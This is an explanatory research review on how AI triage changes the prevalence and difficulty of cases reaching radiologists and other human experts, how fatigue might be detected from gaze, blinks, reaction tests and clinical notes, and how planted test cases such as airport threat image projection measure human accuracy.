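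Shift length may matter mainly because it determines when a doctor can sleep. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* includes a trial in which emergency doctors showed cognitive changes after 24-hour shifts but not after 14-hour night shifts. Other trials in the review found no difference in sleepiness or fatigue between long and short shifts, possibly because shorter shifts do not always lead to more sleep.

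The fall in recalls during English screening sessions could be decision fatigue, since "no recall" is a reader's usual answer, but it could equally be a response to the rarity of cancer. A deferral rule that lowers its estimate of an expert's accuracy with every referral therefore needs evidence from the task itself. It should also account for how quickly cases arrive, because 80 cases in four hours is a much heavier workload than 80 in eight.

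## How does triage change the queue that reaches the expert?

Triage changes how many cases reach the expert, how common positives are among them, the order in which they arrive, and how much effort the average case takes. These changes often happen together and can have opposing effects on accuracy.

### Two ways to split 1,000 mammograms

Suppose 1,000 screening examinations include six that show cancer. If a model clears the 600 with the lowest risk and misses 2% of the cancers, radiologists read the remaining 400, which contain an average of 5.88 cancers. Prevalence in their queue rises from 0.6% to about 1.5%.

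Now suppose the model clears no examinations but directly recalls the 20 women with the highest risk, and that these 20 have 70% of the cancers. The other 980 examinations contain 1.8 cancers, so prevalence falls to about 0.18%. The 70% may be optimistic, since AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans* reports only about half, which would mean prevalence falls to 0.31%.

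People usually require more evidence when positives are rarer. Their criterion, c, should therefore become looser when a model clears normal cases and stricter when it removes obvious cancers. We can calculate the size of this change from the formula for the criterion that minimises errors. Treating a miss as worse than a false alarm lowers c by the same amount at every prevalence, so it does not affect the size of the change.

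| Design | Examinations left | Cancers left | Prevalence | Best change in c if d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No triage | 1,000 | 6 | 0.60% | None |
| Clear the 600 lowest | 400 | 5.88 | 1.47% | −0.45 (looser) |
| Recall the 20 highest | 980 | 1.8 | 0.18% | +0.59 (stricter) |
| Both | 380 | 1.68 | 0.44% | +0.15 (slightly stricter) |

For a reader who starts at c = 0, loosening the criterion by 0.45 raises the hit rate from 84% to 93% and the false alarm rate from 16% to 29%. Tightening it by 0.59 lowers them to 66% and 6%.

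Real readers may change much less. Caruso and colleagues' estimate of how the shift grows with the difference in prevalence suggests that a rise from 0.6% to 1.5% would hardly matter. But they had little data below 1%, where a small difference in percentage points is a large difference in odds. Another reason to expect little change is that cancer at 1.5% is only slightly more common than in the clinic where radiologists missed many of the cases Evans and colleagues planted.

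### The remaining cases are a different mix

The calculation also assumes that d′ stays the same, although a model does not remove cases at random. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated triage on 114,229 old mammograms. Radiologists had already read all of them in ordinary practice, so the records show how accurately they read the cases a model would have cleared and those it would have kept.

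| | All examinations | Cleared by the model | Left for radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 114,229 | 85,220 | 29,009 |
| Prevalence | 0.76% | 0.26% | 2.21% |
| Radiologists' hit rate | 83% | 63% | 90% |
| Radiologists' false alarm rate | 8.1% | 6.8% | 11.9% |

The radiologists' hit rate is 83% on all the cases and 90% on the cases the model would have left them, although no reader did anything differently. The calculated criterion also falls, from 0.22 to −0.04, as if readers had responded to the higher prevalence. A hospital that compared its radiologists' hit rates before and after introducing triage could therefore see an improvement that came entirely from the change in cases. To measure a change in the readers, it would have to compare similar cases from both queues.

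At this threshold, the model would have cleared 141 cancers that radiologists had caught. Bernstein and colleagues consider whether radiologists might make up for this by finding more cancers in the remaining queue, which is smaller and has a higher proportion of cancers. If they found 30% of the 66 cancers they had missed in that queue, the net loss would still be about 121. At a lower threshold, the model would clear only 36% of examinations and miss 30 cancers that radiologists had caught. Finding 30% of the 129 missed cancers in the remaining queue would more than make up for that loss. But the 30% is hypothetical and the true figure is unknown. Radiologists might also recall more healthy women.

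Prevalence can change even more with chest X-rays. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of AI that separated normal images from abnormal ones, and the share it classed as normal ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. At visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates, AI cleared 71.5% of 1.3 million X-rays, and the study's counts imply that prevalence rose from 1.5% overall to 5.1% in the rest. In the study with the 99.8% figure, from India, AI left only 2,026 of about a million images in the queue, and all but four were abnormal. A person reviewing that queue could be right almost every time by always answering "abnormal", but would never see the third of abnormal images that the AI had cleared.

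### Types of triage workflow

In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) distinguish several ways of adding AI to screening. The table lists the ones that change people's queues, along with two others: an extra review of cases that people have cleared and a reordered worklist.

| Design | What people read | Prevalence in their queue |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing normals | Everything above a risk threshold | Higher |
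| Referring uncertain cases | The middle of the range, while AI clears the lowest risks and recalls the highest | Higher or lower, depending on the two thresholds |
| One or two readers by risk | Every case once, and high-risk cases twice | Unchanged for all cases together, much higher for second readings |
| AI as second reader | Every case once, then disputed or suspicious cases again | Unchanged at first, higher in the second review |
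| Extra review | Every case as usual, then those that people cleared but AI flagged | Unchanged at first, variable in the extra queue |
| Reordered worklist | Every case, most urgent first | Unchanged overall, high at first and low at the end |

MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden, used the third design. AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, about 90% of the total, and two read those with a score of 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, the AI version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. If the same were true of the 1,000 examinations above, prevalence would be about 5.2% in the top 100 and 0.09% in the other 900. A radiologist who read the two groups separately on the same day would see prevalence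 change about sixtyfold between them.

### Fewer cases, but slower ones

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. The AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal. A "safety net" alerted radiologists when they cleared an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists still read every examination and chose each time whether to use the software that displayed the AI results.

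In the study, screening found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations tagged normal, or about one in 5,800. If those examinations were removed from the queue, 1.4% of the remaining ones would be cancer cases, close to the 1.5% in the example. These figures exclude cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

With the AI software, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. Removing the normal ones would therefore cut the number of examinations by 59% but reading time by only about 46%. A batch of 200 of the remaining examinations would take around 3 hours 40 minutes to read, compared with 2 hours 50 minutes for an unfiltered batch of the same size. A fatigue estimate based only on the number of cases would be the same for both batches. However, the normal tag may have made radiologists read faster, so the difference in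 difficulty could be smaller than these times suggest.

Some German radiologists read all the examinations tagged normal in one run, then switched to other software for the rest. While reading the examinations tagged normal, a radiologist could work for weeks without seeing a cancer that anyone would detect.

### Urgent cases first

Reordering keeps every case in the queue. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) tested reordering with eight radiologists and 1,054 chest X-rays at a hospital in Singapore. The radiologists first read the images in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they read the same images again, starting with those the AI classed as most urgent and using a tool that drafted reports from the AI findings.

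| AI category | Number of X-rays | Median wait for a report, order of arrival | Median wait for a report, AI order and drafting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 28 | 563 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Urgent | 442 | 700 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Non-urgent | 169 | 684 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Normal | 415 | 672 minutes | 64 minutes |

The wait is measured from the start of the reading session. Even normal cases were finished about ten hours sooner, which reordering alone cannot explain, since moving some cases forward moves others back. The drafting tool probably accounts for much of the gain, because the median time spent on each report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. But critical cases were now finished well before normal ones, whereas previously their waits had not differed significantly.

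Sridharan and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but there are reasons to expect the order of cases to affect it. Abnormal cases come mostly at the start, when the reader is fresh. The session then ends with a long run of normal cases, when the reader has been working longest and has grown used to answering "no". Any decline in accuracy therefore affects mostly healthy patients, but also patients whose disease the AI has missed.

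### Results for the whole system

Trials of AI in breast screening mostly report how the AI and the radiologists perform together. Sossavi and colleagues combined 13 studies with about a million examinations. Compared with conventional reading, triage found about the same number of cancers (ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07), led to 11% fewer recalls and cut initial readings by 44% to 70%. Most of the studies were simulations on old data, which reused the answers radiologists had given when reading the original queue.

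MASAI changed the real queue. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results for almost 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

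Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. The interval cancer rate met the trial's noninferiority test, and the rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings.

This is strong evidence that the arrangement works, but it does not show how the readers changed. AI also marked suspicious areas on higher-scoring images, which could have raised sensitivity even if prevalence did not affect the readers. A single reader could have become less accurate on low-risk cases without lowering the total much, because those cases contain so few cancers.

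GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in north-east Scotland, combined live use of AI with simulation. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) compared 17 workflows in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. In the main one, AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first reader that a woman needs no recall. Senior readers also review any case that people have cleared but AI has flagged. This workflow would find 10.4% more cancers with up to 31% fewer readings and almost the same number of recalls.

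During real screening, AI flagged 1,345 examinations that people had cleared. Senior readers gave these an extra review and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Confirmed cancers therefore made up only 0.8% of the flagged examinations, slightly less than the 1.0% that ordinary reading had found among all the women. Cancer may not be common among the cases AI flags as suspicious, especially when people have already removed the clearer cancers.

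The savings in readings were simulated. The second reader's answers were recorded while working through a full list of cases, but in practice that reader would see only the cases that the first reader or the AI flagged as suspicious. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed workload does not affect accuracy. They also could not measure the readers' true sensitivity, because three years of follow-up were not yet available.

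### What people did in the altered queue

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring people's own hits and false alarms. The study compared two human readers with one human reader plus AI, using old mammograms from 50,000 women at two English screening centres. Pairs of readers then arbitrated, or made the final decision on disputed cases. One centre also sent them every case that both readers wanted to recall, so its figures cover arbitrators' decisions on all the cases that either reader had flagged.

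| Arbitration at that centre | Two human readers | One human reader plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 2,558 | 3,125 |
| Hit rate | 84% | 74% |
| False alarm rate | 30% | 25% |

The last two rows follow from the centre's results before and after arbitration. The kind of cancer in each queue can explain much of the lower hit rate, but prevalence cannot, because it was about 8% in both. Arbitrators recalled about 90% of the cancers that the original screening had found, whichever queue they were in. The other cancers were found only later, between screening rounds or at the next one. AI more than doubled the number of these in the queue, but arbitrators recalled only about a quarter of them, compared with half in the queue from two human readers.

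Across both centres, arbitrators rejected 93 cancers that AI had flagged, but they correctly rejected 74% of its false alarms. Some of the 93 rejections were reasonable given what the arbitrators saw, because AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known. The arbitrators were re-reading old cases, so their decisions had no consequences for patients, and the study tested arbitration but not the first reading.

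The German study offers weaker evidence from real screening. Among examinations that AI considered normal, radiologists recalled 1.23% of women when at least one reader used the AI software and 1.08% when neither did. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 0.23 without it. Readers who saw the "normal" tag may have overlooked more cancers, but these rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI.

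Recalls rose in the Spanish trial, where AI cleared the low-risk mammograms. Radiologists may have recalled patients more readily because cancer was more common among the mammograms they read, but the AI support they received could also explain the rise.

All these measurements come from breast screening, but the same arithmetic applies to the queues of content moderators and of people who approve AI agents' actions. A filter that only deletes obvious violations makes violations rarer among the posts that moderators see. A system that automatically approves an agent's routine actions makes harmful actions more common among those a person has to check.

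## Can fatigue be detected from gaze, timing and physiological signals?

A screening service can easily record the time of day and how many cases an expert has read, but these are rough guides to fatigue because people differ in how they slept and how well they cope with long hours. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of fatigue in people's reactions, eyes, brains and hearts, and in the work itself. Many of these signs change when people go without sleep, but few studies have tested whether they predict mistakes.

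Researchers evaluate a fatigue detector by comparing its output with a reference standard, a separate measure that they treat as the truth. The standard is usually hours awake, self-reported tiredness or performance on a reaction test.

### A three-minute reaction test

The best-known reaction test is the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT). A stimulus appears on a screen at random intervals, and the person responds as quickly as possible. Researchers count lapses (slow or missing responses) and false starts. In *Maximizing Sensitivity of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) to Sleep Loss*, Basner and Dinges (2011) looked for the scoring method and test duration that best separated sleep-deprived people from alert ones.

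In *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test*, Mollicone, Kan and colleagues (2023) analysed 95,493 three-minute tests taken by air ambulance staff. Twelve or more errors counted as a failure, and staff failed 2.1% of the tests. At the start of a duty period, they also reported how long they had slept.

| Sleep in the previous 24 hours | Tests | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 hours | 951 | 4.5% |
| 4 to 7 hours | 26,323 | 2.4% |
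| 7 to 9 hours | 27,340 | 1.5% |
| Over 9 hours | 2,333 | 2.3% |

People who had slept under four hours failed three times as often as those who had slept seven to nine, but they still passed over 95% of their tests. They may have coped well, or the pass threshold may have been too lenient. Mollicone and colleagues did not record mistakes at work, so it is unclear which. They all work for either the company that makes the test or the ambulance operator.

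The PVT also interrupts the work. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (2026) points out that air traffic controllers cannot take it on live duty without diverting attention from the traffic. A radiologist could take it between batches, but a three-minute test takes about as long as an English screening expert needs to read three women's mammograms.

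### Eyelids, blinks and pupils

A camera can monitor drowsiness without interrupting anyone. The most thoroughly tested measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of time the eyes are more than 80% closed. *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* (Abe, 2023) describes a 1998 study in which ten adults stayed awake for 42 hours. PERCLOS tracked their lapses on the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT) better than brain activity or blinks did. In similar studies of 24 and nine people, PERCLOS was again the best single measure, although a heart-rate measure came close in one of them. Pupil size was among the measures that did worse, and it is also awkward to use in a reading room because pupils respond to image brightness.

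PERCLOS is less reliable when sleep loss is milder or conditions are more realistic. It did not change in a driving simulator when people had lost two to four hours of sleep. In a test on a closed track after 29 hours awake, it rose in drivers aged 21 to 33 but not in those aged 50 to 65, although the older drivers' lane keeping also worsened. Abe suggests that inattention may have impaired their driving while they were still awake. PERCLOS would likewise miss a radiologist whose mind wanders while their eyes are open.

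Chen, Sudin and colleagues recorded the blinks of 23 breast screening readers (*Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*, 2023). Each read 40 three-dimensional mammograms in random order, which took almost two hours on average. The average blink lasted 49 milliseconds in the first case and lengthened by 0.38 milliseconds per case, or about 15 milliseconds over the session. The camera took a picture only every 17 milliseconds, so the change is visible only in averages over many blinks.

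The readers' accuracy did not change significantly. Chen's team suggests that the short breaks needed every 40 minutes to copy data may have reduced fatigue. The study was also too small to rule out a decline, since the confidence interval for the whole session ranged from a 42% fall in the odds of a correct answer to a threefold rise. The study therefore shows that blinks change during reading, but not that longer blinks indicate lower accuracy.

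### Brain and heart signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Slow waves in the recording become stronger when people stay awake past their usual bedtime. In one study that Abe reviews, 16 adults drove a simulator through the night. A classifier that combined EEG with electrical recordings of eye movements identified both self-reported sleepiness and poor lane-keeping better than PERCLOS did. But electrodes are inconvenient for daily work, and movements and blinks disturb the signal.

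A smartwatch can measure heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, but the meaning of this signal is uncertain. *Home-Based Dynamics of Sleepiness-Related Conditions Starting at Biological Evening and Later* discusses the ratio of slow to fast variation, which fell in drowsy drivers in some studies and rose in others. This may be because the effort to stay awake also affects the ratio.

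Liu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Applying a Smartwatch to Predict Work-related Fatigue for Emergency Healthcare Professionals*, gave smartwatches to doctors and nurses in an emergency department and trained models on the data. Because the models predict fatigue, even an accurate one would not show whether the wearer was making more mistakes.

### Where tired readers look

Gaze is closer to the radiologist's task. People see fine detail only at the centre of their vision, so they examine an image through a series of fixations, or brief pauses of the eye. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* (Krupinski, 2014) explains that readers who search efficiently and decide correctly generally look at the abnormality sooner and spend less time on the image. An eye tracker can also record which areas the reader never looked at directly.

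When Hanna and colleagues tested radiologists during a day shift and after a night shift, several gaze measures changed along with accuracy. If the values are normally distributed, their averages and spread give a rough estimate of how often each measure would correctly pick out the night-shift reading from a random pair of one day-shift and one night-shift reading, compared with 50% for guessing.

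| Measure, per image | Day shift | After night shift | Correct identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fixations | 65 | 105 | 70% |
| Time before first looking at the fracture | 11.1 seconds | 14.9 seconds | 66% |
| Total viewing time | 24.8 seconds | 35.9 seconds | 64% |
| Average length of a fixation | 0.32 seconds | 0.34 seconds | 58% |

All four differences were statistically significant, but one image provides little information about the reader's state. Averaging over many images would help, but it would delay the warning. In addition, a computer can calculate the time before the reader first looks at a fracture only if the fracture's location is already known.

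The changes also differ between tasks. *Neonatal Pain Assessment After Night Shifts in NICU Professionals* (2026) compared how staff looked at newborn babies before and after a night shift. Most gaze measures did not change significantly. Fixations on the baby's body shortened from 263 to 238 milliseconds, whereas the radiologists' fixations became longer.

### Reading times and edited reports

Hospital software already records how long each case takes, but tired readers may speed up or slow down. Hanna and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists read the last five CT scans of the colon 29% faster than the first five. In Hanna's own study, readers slowed down after a night shift. To explain the difference, the team suggests that people become impatient at the end of a day but sleepy after a night, or that its readers took more care because they knew they were being observed.

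Reading time also depends on the case. In *Effect of fatigue on reading computed tomography examination*, Krupinski and Schartz found that rested readers spent longer on scans with more injuries, while tired readers did not. On scans without fractures, rested and tired readers took the same time. A short reading time could therefore mean that the scan was simple or that a tired reader had stopped too soon. In English breast screening, experts sped up by a quarter over a long session without finding significantly fewer cancers.

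Corrections to reports may also be a sign of fatigue. Vosshenrich and colleagues compared 117,402 draft reports by radiology residents in Basel with the final versions that senior staff approved. According to the dictation software company Dolbey, the drafts needed more editing as shifts went on. Edits can correct wording as well as diagnoses, so this is only indirect evidence of more diagnostic errors.

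### Fatigue in the wording of clinical notes

Chao-Chun Hsu, Ziad Obermeyer and Chenhao Tan trained a model to recognise tired doctors from their writing. The University of Chicago's *Can a Doctor’s Notes Reveal When They’re Tired?* reports that they used more than 129,000 emergency department notes. The notes date from 2010 to 2012 and come from the Mass General Brigham hospitals, according to TechTarget's *Machine learning unlocks insights into physician fatigue*. The model learned to distinguish notes by doctors who had worked at least five of the previous seven days from notes by more rested doctors.

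A language model could more easily guess each next word in notes from the busier doctors. Those notes also contained fewer first-person pronouns and phrases such as "I think". The model that scored fatigue gave higher scores to notes from overnight shifts and from doctors who had seen many patients, although its training labels did not include shift time or patient numbers.

Hsu and colleagues then compared the scores with the yield of testing for heart attacks, meaning the share of tests that find one. Few studies of fatigue detectors check their scores against a medical decision in this way. Yield was 19% lower for each standard deviation increase in the fatigue score, and it was more closely related to the score than to the number of recent shifts.

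This is better evidence than a correlation with sleepiness, but yield is an incomplete measure of accuracy. It falls when doctors test more low-risk patients, even if they miss no more heart attacks, and it leaves out heart attacks in untested patients. Differences between patients may also explain part of the correlation. Vague symptoms might lead a doctor both to write a formulaic note and to order a test that finds nothing.

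Notes written by large language models scored 74% higher for fatigue than doctors' notes. Language models don't get tired, so the score must partly measure a writing style that tired doctors share. The score would become useless for detecting fatigue in hospitals where AI drafts the notes.

### From tiredness to errors

Taylor-Phillips and Stinton found very little research connecting fatigue measures with errors in radiology. They recommend taking several simple measures from the same radiologists at the same time and comparing them with real error rates. For triage, the comparison would also have to show that a sensor improves on predictions from the hour, the number of cases read and the difficulty of the next case, since the system could use those without a sensor.

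A study linking these signals to reading errors would need a lot of data. If six women in 1,000 have cancer and a reader misses 15% of the cancers, the reader misses about one cancer per 1,000 examinations. Planted cancer cases would supply more errors to learn from.

### How often an alarm would be right

Even a fairly accurate detector raises many false alarms if impairment is uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 work periods are impaired, and a detector has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. It flags 80 of the impaired periods but also 180 of the 900 normal ones, so only 80 of its 260 alarms, or 31%, are correct. If 2% of periods were impaired, only about 8% of alarms would be correct. For 80% of alarms to be correct when 10% of periods are impaired, specificity would have to be about 98%.

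A deferral rule should often leave a case with the expert even after a fatigue alarm. Suppose that on a given case the model is right 85% of the time, a rested expert 90% and an impaired expert 80%. After an alarm, the chance that the expert is impaired is 31%, so the expert's expected accuracy is 86.9%, still above the model's. The model should take over only if the chance of impairment is above 50%. Without an alarm, the expert's expected accuracy is 89.7%, so the detector can change the decision only on cases where the model's accuracy is between about 87% and 90%.

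A deferral rule needs an estimate of the expert's current accuracy on the kind of case in question, not just a label such as "tired". It also needs a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, because the system should give a noisy sensor little weight and keep its estimate close to the expert's usual accuracy.

The estimate must also arrive before the expert decides. Abe reports that PERCLOS is less accurate when measured over shorter periods, and an English screening expert spends only about a minute on each woman's mammograms. Doctors usually write clinical notes after ordering tests, so a fatigue score based on a note could help only with later patients. Measurements before work may be more useful. In a two-week study of night-shift workers, blink length and PERCLOS before a drive were the best predictors of eye closures longer than half a second during it. Those closures are a sign of sleepiness,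 but not necessarily of driving errors.

### Differences between people

Chua, Yeo and colleagues (2014), in *Individual differences in physiologic measures are stable across repeated exposures*, kept 12 young men awake for at least 26 hours on two occasions, at least ten weeks apart. The men differed considerably in how their eyelids, blinks, heart rate and one type of brain wave responded to sleep loss, but each man responded similarly both times. After adjustment for rested values, stable differences between the men accounted for 67% to 91% of the variation in these measures.

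A single threshold for everyone would therefore flag some people too often and others too rarely. The differences were stable, which suggests that calibrating a detector to each person could work. However, calibration requires measurements when the person is tired as well as rested, and few hospitals would keep radiologists awake all night to get them. The study also tested only twelve healthy young men, and it does not show whether responses to a busy afternoon are equally stable.

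### Should employers monitor fatigue?

Monitoring could stop a tired expert before they harm a patient, and it can also help the workers. Abe describes a study of truck drivers in which feedback on lane-keeping, PERCLOS and PVT results improved driving at night, and the drivers slept longer on their days off. At the air ambulance company, staff who felt unfit after seeing their results could leave duty without penalty. Records could also help staff show that a schedule gives them too little time to sleep.

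Managers could use the same records to discipline workers, even though most of the people flagged in the example above would have done nothing wrong. The signals can also reflect illness. PERCLOS rises more during a task in people with multiple sclerosis, and Mollicone and colleagues suggest that medical conditions may explain why people who slept over nine hours failed more PVTs. Workers who fear the consequences can try to hide their fatigue, and strong incentives can offset the effects of sleep loss on performance for up to 36 hours. Managers may also blame the person who triggered the alarm when the problem is a shortage of staff.

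Taylor-Phillips and Stinton argue that measures against fatigue should help radiologists manage it themselves rather than be imposed from above. Showing fatigue monitoring results only to the radiologist would fit this principle and avoid many of the harms. But if a deferral rule used those results to send tired radiologists fewer cases, anyone who could see the referral records might still work out who had been tired.

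## Do planted test cases reveal a decline, and do they prevent it?

Sensors can pick up signs of tiredness, but planted cases measure accuracy directly, because the employer already knows the right answers. Many airports add them to security screeners' work throughout the day, both to measure how well each screener finds weapons and to make weapons seem less rare, since people miss a larger share of rare targets.

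### Threat image projection

Airport screeners inspect X-ray images of bags, and almost none of the bags contain a bomb or a gun. Threat image projection (TIP) supplies artificial ones. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe the procedure:

1. The software picks a small share of passengers' bags at random, usually 1% to 4%.
2. It merges a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item with the image of the real bag, at a random position.
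3. The screener judges the image without knowing whether it contains a projection, and presses a button if something looks suspicious.
4. A message immediately tells the screener whether there was a projection. Screeners also get a message when they miss one.
5. If there was a projection, the screener inspects the bag again without it. If the screener raised an alarm and there was none, colleagues examine the bag itself.
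6. The system records a hit or a miss, and the airport works out each screener's hit rate, often every six months.

European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

### Hit rates by minutes at the screen

EU rules also limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they take a break or change tasks. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) write in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that the limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance. Researchers can use TIP records to check the limit against real work.

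Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed sessions of up to 30 minutes at one airport. Screeners' hit rate stayed stable when they inspected bags slowly, but when they inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

Buser and colleagues then ran the four-month experiment mentioned earlier, in which 22 screeners could work for up to an hour and chose when to stop, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes. In the long sessions, the hit rate fell only at high workload, where the published odds ratios imply that each standard deviation of extra time lowered the odds of detection by about 19%. At average workload the figure was 7%, which could be chance. The long sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, so the results for the full hour come only from people who felt able to continue.

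In a much larger data set, the decline was tiny. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 642,035 planted images and 1,482 screeners in sessions of up to 25 minutes. The hit rate started at about 87%. The odds ratios imply that, for each standard deviation of extra screening time, it fell by 0.3 percentage points at average workload and 0.4 at high workload. Differences between individual screeners were much larger.

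None of these studies can show whether screeners lost discriminability or adopted a stricter criterion, because TIP usually provides no false alarm rate. The system counts the bags that screeners reject, but many of those rejections are correct because the bag contains a forbidden item, such as a large bottle of liquid. In the four-month experiment, screeners also worked faster and rejected fewer bags as a session went on, which suggests a stricter criterion.

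A laboratory test that included harmless bags supports this explanation. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports that 71 professional screeners inspected images for an hour, with or without breaks. Their ability to tell threats from harmless bags did not fall, and it rose slightly after the first 20 minutes. They became stricter over time when one bag in eight contained a threat, and less strict when half did. Breaks made no difference to accuracy, but screeners without breaks reported more distress.

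### How many planted cases does a comparison need?

The field studies could detect small changes because they pooled many people. To compare hit rates in two periods, such as the start and end of a shift, the number of planted positives needed in each period is approximately

n = [ 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates and p̄ is their average. The number 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

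| Fall in hit rate | Planted positives needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 20 |
| 90% to 80% | 199 |
| 94% to 87%, as at the busy airport | 275 |
| 90% to 85% | 686 |
| 88.6% to 84.8%, as in Norwegian breast screening | About 1,250 |

It takes about 200 planted positives in each period to detect a fall in the hit rate from 90% to 80%. In the four-month experiment, screeners on the usual schedule saw an average of 175 planted images in 64 sessions, or fewer than three per session. At that rate, one person would take around 37 weeks to see the roughly 400 images an airport would need to compare the first and second halves of that person's sessions.

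With fewer cases, chance misses can easily be mistaken for fatigue. Suppose a supervisor plants ten positives late in a shift and becomes concerned if the screener misses two or more. A screener whose hit rate is still 90% will miss that many in 26% of shifts, while one whose hit rate has fallen to 80% will do so in only 62%.

Planted cases can track the accuracy of a team, or of one person over months, but they can seldom show a decline in one person within one shift unless accuracy falls sharply, for example from 90% to 50%. If each person in a team of 20 answers ten planted cases per period, the team produces 200 answers, but their average may hide a large decline in a few people.

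Even a team of radiologists needs a long time to accumulate enough cancer cases for a test. Evans and colleagues planted 50 cancers among real mammograms over nine months. Without planted cases, collecting 200 cancers at a prevalence of 0.3% would take about 67,000 mammograms.

Data annotation suits this method better. Companies that pay people to label data often mix in "gold questions", whose answers they already know, and many labels take only seconds. An annotator who labels 600 posts an hour, 10% of them planted, answers 200 gold questions in just over three hours. At that rate, a few days of work provide enough answers to compare mornings with afternoons, but still not enough to track accuracy from hour to hour.

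### Do the scores reflect real detection?

Airports mainly use TIP to compare screeners with each other, so the scores need to be reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. Buser and colleagues estimated it from 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners over four years. On average, a reliability of 0.7 required 125 images per screener, 0.8 required 214 and 0.9 required 481. Screeners saw about 345 images every six months. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the screener. The same formula gives a reliability of about 0.05 for the three images in a typical session, so a ranking based on one session would reflect almost entirely chance.

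The number of test images needed to score screeners with a reliability of 0.7 roughly doubled over the four years, from 93 to 189, because hit rates rose and screeners' scores became more alike. Screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise images they had seen before.

A reliable score can still measure the wrong skill, so Buser and colleagues compared screeners' TIP scores with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP hit rate, the odds of finding the item in a covert test were about 1.5 times as high. However, screeners found only 79% of the items in covert tests, which was lower than their TIP hit rate. TIP can therefore distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones, but it overstates how many real prohibited items they would find.

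One reason is that some projections look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images from their airport. In 34% of the images, the screeners saw either an artefact, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items the software had placed among loose objects in a tray and 8% for items it had placed in a bag.

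Artefacts could also hide a decline. A tired screener might still notice a gun floating at an odd angle but miss one that a passenger has packed carefully. The TIP hit rate would then stay high while detection of real weapons fell.

### Bursts of common targets

Planted cases might also prevent misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes how Wolfe's team reduced misses in 2007 by adding bursts of common targets. Participants searched 1,000 simulated luggage images, 2% of which contained a target, and received no feedback. Among these images, the researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 in which half the images contained a target and participants did receive feedback. The miss rate was then no higher for rare targets than for common ones. Discriminability (d′) stayed about the same, because false alarms rose as misses fell.

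Two later studies, one of airport screeners and one of laboratory staff checking cells for cervical cancer, found that such blocks also increased d′. In all three studies, the blocks made people more willing to report a target. But the benefit fades within a few dozen images, and the 2007 design added 400 images to every 1,000.

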